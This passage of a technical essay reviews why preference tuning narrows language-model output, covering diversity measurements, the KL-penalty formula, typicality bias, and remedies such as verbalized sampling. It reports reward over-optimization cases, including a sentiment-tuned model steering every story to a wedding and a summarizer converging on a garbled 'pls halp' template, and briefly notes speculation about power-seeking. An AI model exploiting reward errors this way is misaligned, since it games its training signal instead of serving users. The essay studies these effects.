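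They also tested whether reasoning before answering was responsible for the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer directly. They concluded that this did not restore diversity, and their detailed results support that conclusion on most tasks but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Quality fell sharply on some of the summarization tasks, so part of the added variety may come from bad summaries.

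Gwern's point about measurement holds up well. Diversity of wording rose from 0.23 in the base model's stories to 0.80 in Think's, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that tuning made the stories much more varied. Part of the rise may come from Think repeating itself less, since repetition is a common fault of base models. The stories were still not identical in content, because on a third measure they contradicted one another about what happened. Although Think's stories were more alike in meaning, an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

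The losses were largest on prompts about contested values, where Think lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity. Those prompts are probably the closest in the study to the controversial questions that janus suspected had led to the stock answer about bugs.

Some of the decline in variety was an improvement. A model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. For six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the decline remained when they compared only correct answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent remained, so nearly all the lost variety had consisted of faulty programs. In math, 57 to 64 percent remained, and in a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent remained. This calculation is impossible for stories or contested questions, which have no single correct answer.

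### How much this clears RLHF

The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weak evidence about whether RLHF narrows output. OpenAI's method rewarded answers that a model of human judgment rated highly, while the Olmo developers mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, such as the solution to a math problem. Such a reward does little to favor one way of writing a story over another, and RL-Zero's stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better.

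RL-Zero had also changed less overall. On grade-school math problems, its versions solved between 50 and 61 percent at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. A method that barely changes a model's performance will probably preserve much of its variety too. Where reinforcement learning had more effect, it could narrow the output considerably. On the same problems, the final stage of Instruct's training removed diversity equal to 37 percent of the base model's, although some of that loss again came from removing wrong answers.

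DPO is the study's closest equivalent to training on human preferences, and in Instruct it removed 23 percent of the base model's diversity. But some of its preference pairs reflected a GPT model's judgments rather than people's, and unlike in PPO, the model does not write new answers during DPO training. No stage of the Olmo 3 comparison reproduces how OpenAI trained text-davinci-003.

The question that Leike's answer left open in 2022 also applies to Think. Think's SFT examples came from two models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through extensive reinforcement learning. If that training had narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, Think would have learned the narrower range by imitation, and the lost diversity would still appear in the table under SFT. Separating the effect of SFT from narrowing inherited from DeepSeek-R1 would take an SFT stage of the same size on answers from people or base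 models, which the study does not include.

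## Why optimizing for preferred answers narrows a distribution

Janus judged text-davinci-002 partly against an ideal predictor, whose uncertainty should match the unpredictability of the text. In a comment on the post, Christiano objected that OpenAI had instead wanted a model that does what the user asks as well as it can. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model puts the probability at 80 percent. A model that samples from its beliefs would answer "Yes" 80 percent of the time and "No" 20 percent. The model Christiano described would answer "Probably" every time, and the user would learn more from that answer even though it never varies.

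Some narrowing is therefore deliberate. But the argument works best for questions where one answer can express the model's uncertainty. A single story can't represent the range of stories a model could write, and a model that always gives the same number isn't producing random numbers. Christiano agreed that the narrowing is sometimes unwanted, and thought OpenAI should also offer customers an untuned model.

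### Rewards that score one answer at a time

A reward model scores one answer to a prompt at a time, so the score can't depend on how often the tuned model gives that answer. Every integer from 0 to 100 is an equally good reply to a request for a random number in that range. If the reward model scores them all equally, a model that always answers 97 gets the same reward as one that picks at random. Christiano pointed out that people's preferences do depend on the whole distribution, since many copies of a model run at once. He expected that training could eventually produce sensible randomness but might need orders of magnitude more labels.

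Gwern noted that training does not penalize a model for telling every user the same knock-knock joke if the reward model rates that joke even slightly above the rest. Gwern also cited an experiment in which the same 25 jokes made up over 90 percent of the 1,008 that ChatGPT generated.

Another commenter, Xuan, attributed the narrowing to people rating every answer on a single scale of goodness. On this view, a base model works as if it first picks a goal for the speaker and then picks words to suit it, and the ratings push the model toward the few goals that score well. Gwern extended the idea, arguing that the reward model combines all the raters' judgments into one standard, and the tuned model learns to write as the single character who meets it.

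The single-character explanation fits text-davinci-002's varied numbers in a Python session, where the output doesn't depend on who is speaking. But the roll of a fair die doesn't depend on the speaker either, and text-davinci-002's simulated rolls heavily favored some numbers, so the single character can't be the whole explanation.

As a remedy, Gwern proposed keeping each rater's labels separate and telling the model which rater to satisfy. A user could then get variety by naming different raters, including invented ones. Christiano doubted that picking a goal at random is a good way to reflect the variety of human goals. He preferred to let the user choose the goal, or to have the model serve several at once.

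### What the KL penalty permits

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which should resist this narrowing. For any one prompt, the distribution that best balances the reward against the penalty has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $y$ is a complete answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the reference model, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. $\pi^*(y)$ is the answer's probability after ideal training, and $Z$ scales the probabilities to sum to 1. In InstructGPT, the reference model was the SFT model.

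Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8. The formula gives:

| Penalty weight β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

On the scale OpenAI used for its reward models, a gap of 0.2 between two answers means labelers prefer the higher-scoring one only about 55 percent of the time. With a light penalty, training turns this slight preference into a model that almost always gives that answer.

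GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that training with this penalty amounts to matching the model to $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ is narrow, a perfect training algorithm will produce a narrow model, so the collapse is built into the objective. They give two reasons why $\pi^*$ is often narrow:

- **Unequal rewards.** The formula turns differences in reward into ratios of probability, and the ratios grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.001$, their example of a low setting, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about $10^{87}$.
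- **Equal rewards.** Two answers with the same reward keep whatever ratio they had in the reference model. The second and third answers above stay at three to two for every value of $\beta$. If SFT has made a good answer rare, RLHF won't make it more common relative to other answers with the same reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that an exponential is never zero, so every answer possible before training remains possible. That is correct, but it rules out only the most extreme kind of collapse. In the last row of the table, the third answer appears about once in 140 samples, so few users would see it.

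Under this formula, an error in the reward could also produce a favorite random number. Suppose the reference model gives each of the 101 numbers equal probability, and a noisy reward model overrates 97 by 0.2. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of 97 rises from 1 percent to 35 percent. Such errors would explain a ranking unrelated to the base model's. OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 this way, although some of the models that supplied its training examples may have been trained with RLHF.

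### Raters who prefer familiar text

Errors in a reward model needn't be random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers systematically favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have often seen, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

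$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The base model's log probability serves as the measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

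If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the exponent is 3. Three equally useful answers with base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent then have probabilities of 78, 17 and 5 percent. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to one third for whole answers instead of single tokens. Typicality bias therefore favors the more typical of equally useful answers, and it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests that have many good answers.

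To measure the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

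This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. The measured values also can't be put directly into the exponent, because the researchers measured log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

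Typicality bias sharpens a distribution without changing the ranking of its answers. This fits the Llama models that West and Potts tested, where tuning amplified the base model's existing tendency to pick 7, but it can't explain why text-davinci-002 favored 97 when its base model did not.

Gwern described a related bias in poetry. Rhyme is easy to recognize, but free verse is harder to judge, so raters probably favor poems that rhyme. The resulting bias toward rhyme is difficult to undo with a prompt. Gwern quoted an experiment in which Sawicki and colleagues gave GPT models 17 of Walt Whitman's poems, which don't rhyme, and asked for more in his style. Only about a quarter of the new poems departed from regular, rhymed verse.

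### Narrowing by selection and imitation

In FeedME, the labelers' filter plays the part of the reward. If $a(y)$ is the chance that a labeler gives answer $y$ the top rating, the answers that survive the filter follow the distribution

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,a(y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of the models that wrote them. This has the same form as the RLHF formula, with $a(y)$ in place of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. A model that imitates the surviving answers perfectly has in effect optimized for the labelers' approval. Repeating the process $n$ times raises $a(y)$ to the power $n$, just as dividing $\beta$ by $n$ would do in RLHF.

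Imitation also narrows a model's output when the examples lack variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* by fine-tuning a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when its training stories covered fewer. In separate experiments, models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely gave less varied output, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further.

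This helps explain why larger tuned models are often less varied, since a larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely. Springer and colleagues asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories and had another model label each story's location, genre and six other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones when asked for one at a time. The trend was less regular in the researchers' own SFT runs, where tuning reduced variety by 1.4, 1.8 and 1.7 points of entropy in models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, respectively.

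### Two over-optimized models

Two early OpenAI models show the effect of over-optimizing a reward. Janus heard about one of them from Christiano. While he was at OpenAI, a team accidentally over-optimized a GPT model for positive sentiment, and its stories then always ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset.

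Christiano thought the reward explained why this model had one attractor for every prompt, while text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts. The reward depended only on the sentiment of the text. The network that predicted sentiment was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding would have scored highest as the continuation of any story. By contrast, labelers who judge how well an answer serves a request will prefer different answers for different prompts.

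Janus speculated that the section break might be a form of power-seeking, in the technical sense of moving to a position with more options, because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. This is a lot to infer from one reported sample. Jozdien thought ending the story was just one of many ways for a simulator to return to the kind of text to which it assigns high probability.

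The other model wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and its output is on record. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained several models against the same reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually labelers preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

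The printed samples come from a model with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. If this is measured in nats, as is usual, the model's typical summary had become more than $10^{108}$ times as likely as it was before this training. Nearly all the samples follow one template, in which someone "stubbornly postponees" something despite a reasonable compromise, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with an abusive demand for change and "pls halp". The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a job search and a gymnastics hobby all follow this template, yet each still gives the rough gist of its post.

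Typicality bias can't have produced this template, since "postponees" is not a familiar word. The reward model was trained on human ratings of only a fairly narrow range of summaries, and probably gave this odd text high scores by mistake. When the penalty is light enough, such a mistake can lead a model to favor text that initially had only a tiny probability.

### Whether the lost variety can be recovered

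The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, the user asks a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. The idea is that a model giving its most likely response would repeat the same joke about coffee each time it was asked for one, but would give five jokes if asked for a list of five. The researchers used embeddings to score the variety of each method's output from 0 to 100, then averaged the results over several models.

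| Task | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and in one comparison it recovered about two thirds of a base model's variety. But well over half of each gain in the table came from just asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93 percent of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87 percent.

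Human judges in *Verbalized Sampling* rated the variety of stories on a four-point scale. Asking for a plain list barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, while also asking for probabilities raised it to 3.06. For jokes, the list alone provided nearly all the improvement. Both kinds of request lowered quality in smaller models.

Prompting can recover variety only if the tuned model still responds to the prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three models toward one side of questions on which cultural values differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The models soon took the trained side by default on nearly every question. With further training, they also became worse at following instructions to take the other side, and eventually gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt asked for. The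 same decline occurred with SFT, DPO and RLHF.

In most of these failures, the model also couldn't recognize which answer matched the requested view. When the researchers briefly trained the worst-affected Llama model to identify the matching answer, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the model mostly kept its trained default. Because so little training was enough, the ability had probably become inaccessible rather than disappeared, although some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. The researchers made the experiment deliberately one-sided and don't offer it as a picture of commercial models. It does suggest that verbalized sampling works as well as it does because the models it was tested on had not lost this much steerability.

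Other researchers change the training itself, often by altering the reward so that variety pays:

- **Raising the reward of rare good answers.** GX-Chen and colleagues add just enough reward to make all good answers equally likely. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, raising the third answer's reward from 0.80 to 0.84 would make it as likely as the second. They report more variety with no loss of quality in both language models and a model that designs molecules.
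- **Dividing the reward by the answer's probability.** *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this so that an outcome earns less as it becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, answers should then appear in proportion to their rewards, which gives 38, 31 and 31 percent in the example.
- **Comparing answers with one another.** *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to answer under six numbered roles. It rewards each answer for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if the answer also passes a quality threshold.

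The last method addresses Christiano's objection that a reward for one answer can't reflect variety across answers. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 from Qwen3-8B, the tuned model it started from. Its average score on general capability tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. But the variety appears only when the prompt assigns the roles. Without them, the model behaves in the standard way, which suits factual questions but leaves its default range of answers narrow. Since the comparison is with another tuned model, it also doesn't show how much of a base model's variety the method restored.

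Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety. They added short tags to the pretraining text to label each passage's topic, location and other features. Fine-tuning trained the model to write good answers that fit given tags, but did not update its predictions of the tags themselves. When answering a prompt, the model first generated tags roughly as varied as those in its pretraining data, then wrote an answer to match.

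At 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between ordinary SFT and the base model, and average scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of ordinary SFT. The method has been shown only on small models, and developers can't add it to an existing base model. When the researchers used it on a 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining, the entropy of its stories was 7.06, closer to the 6.64 of ordinary SFT than to the 7.67 of the full method.
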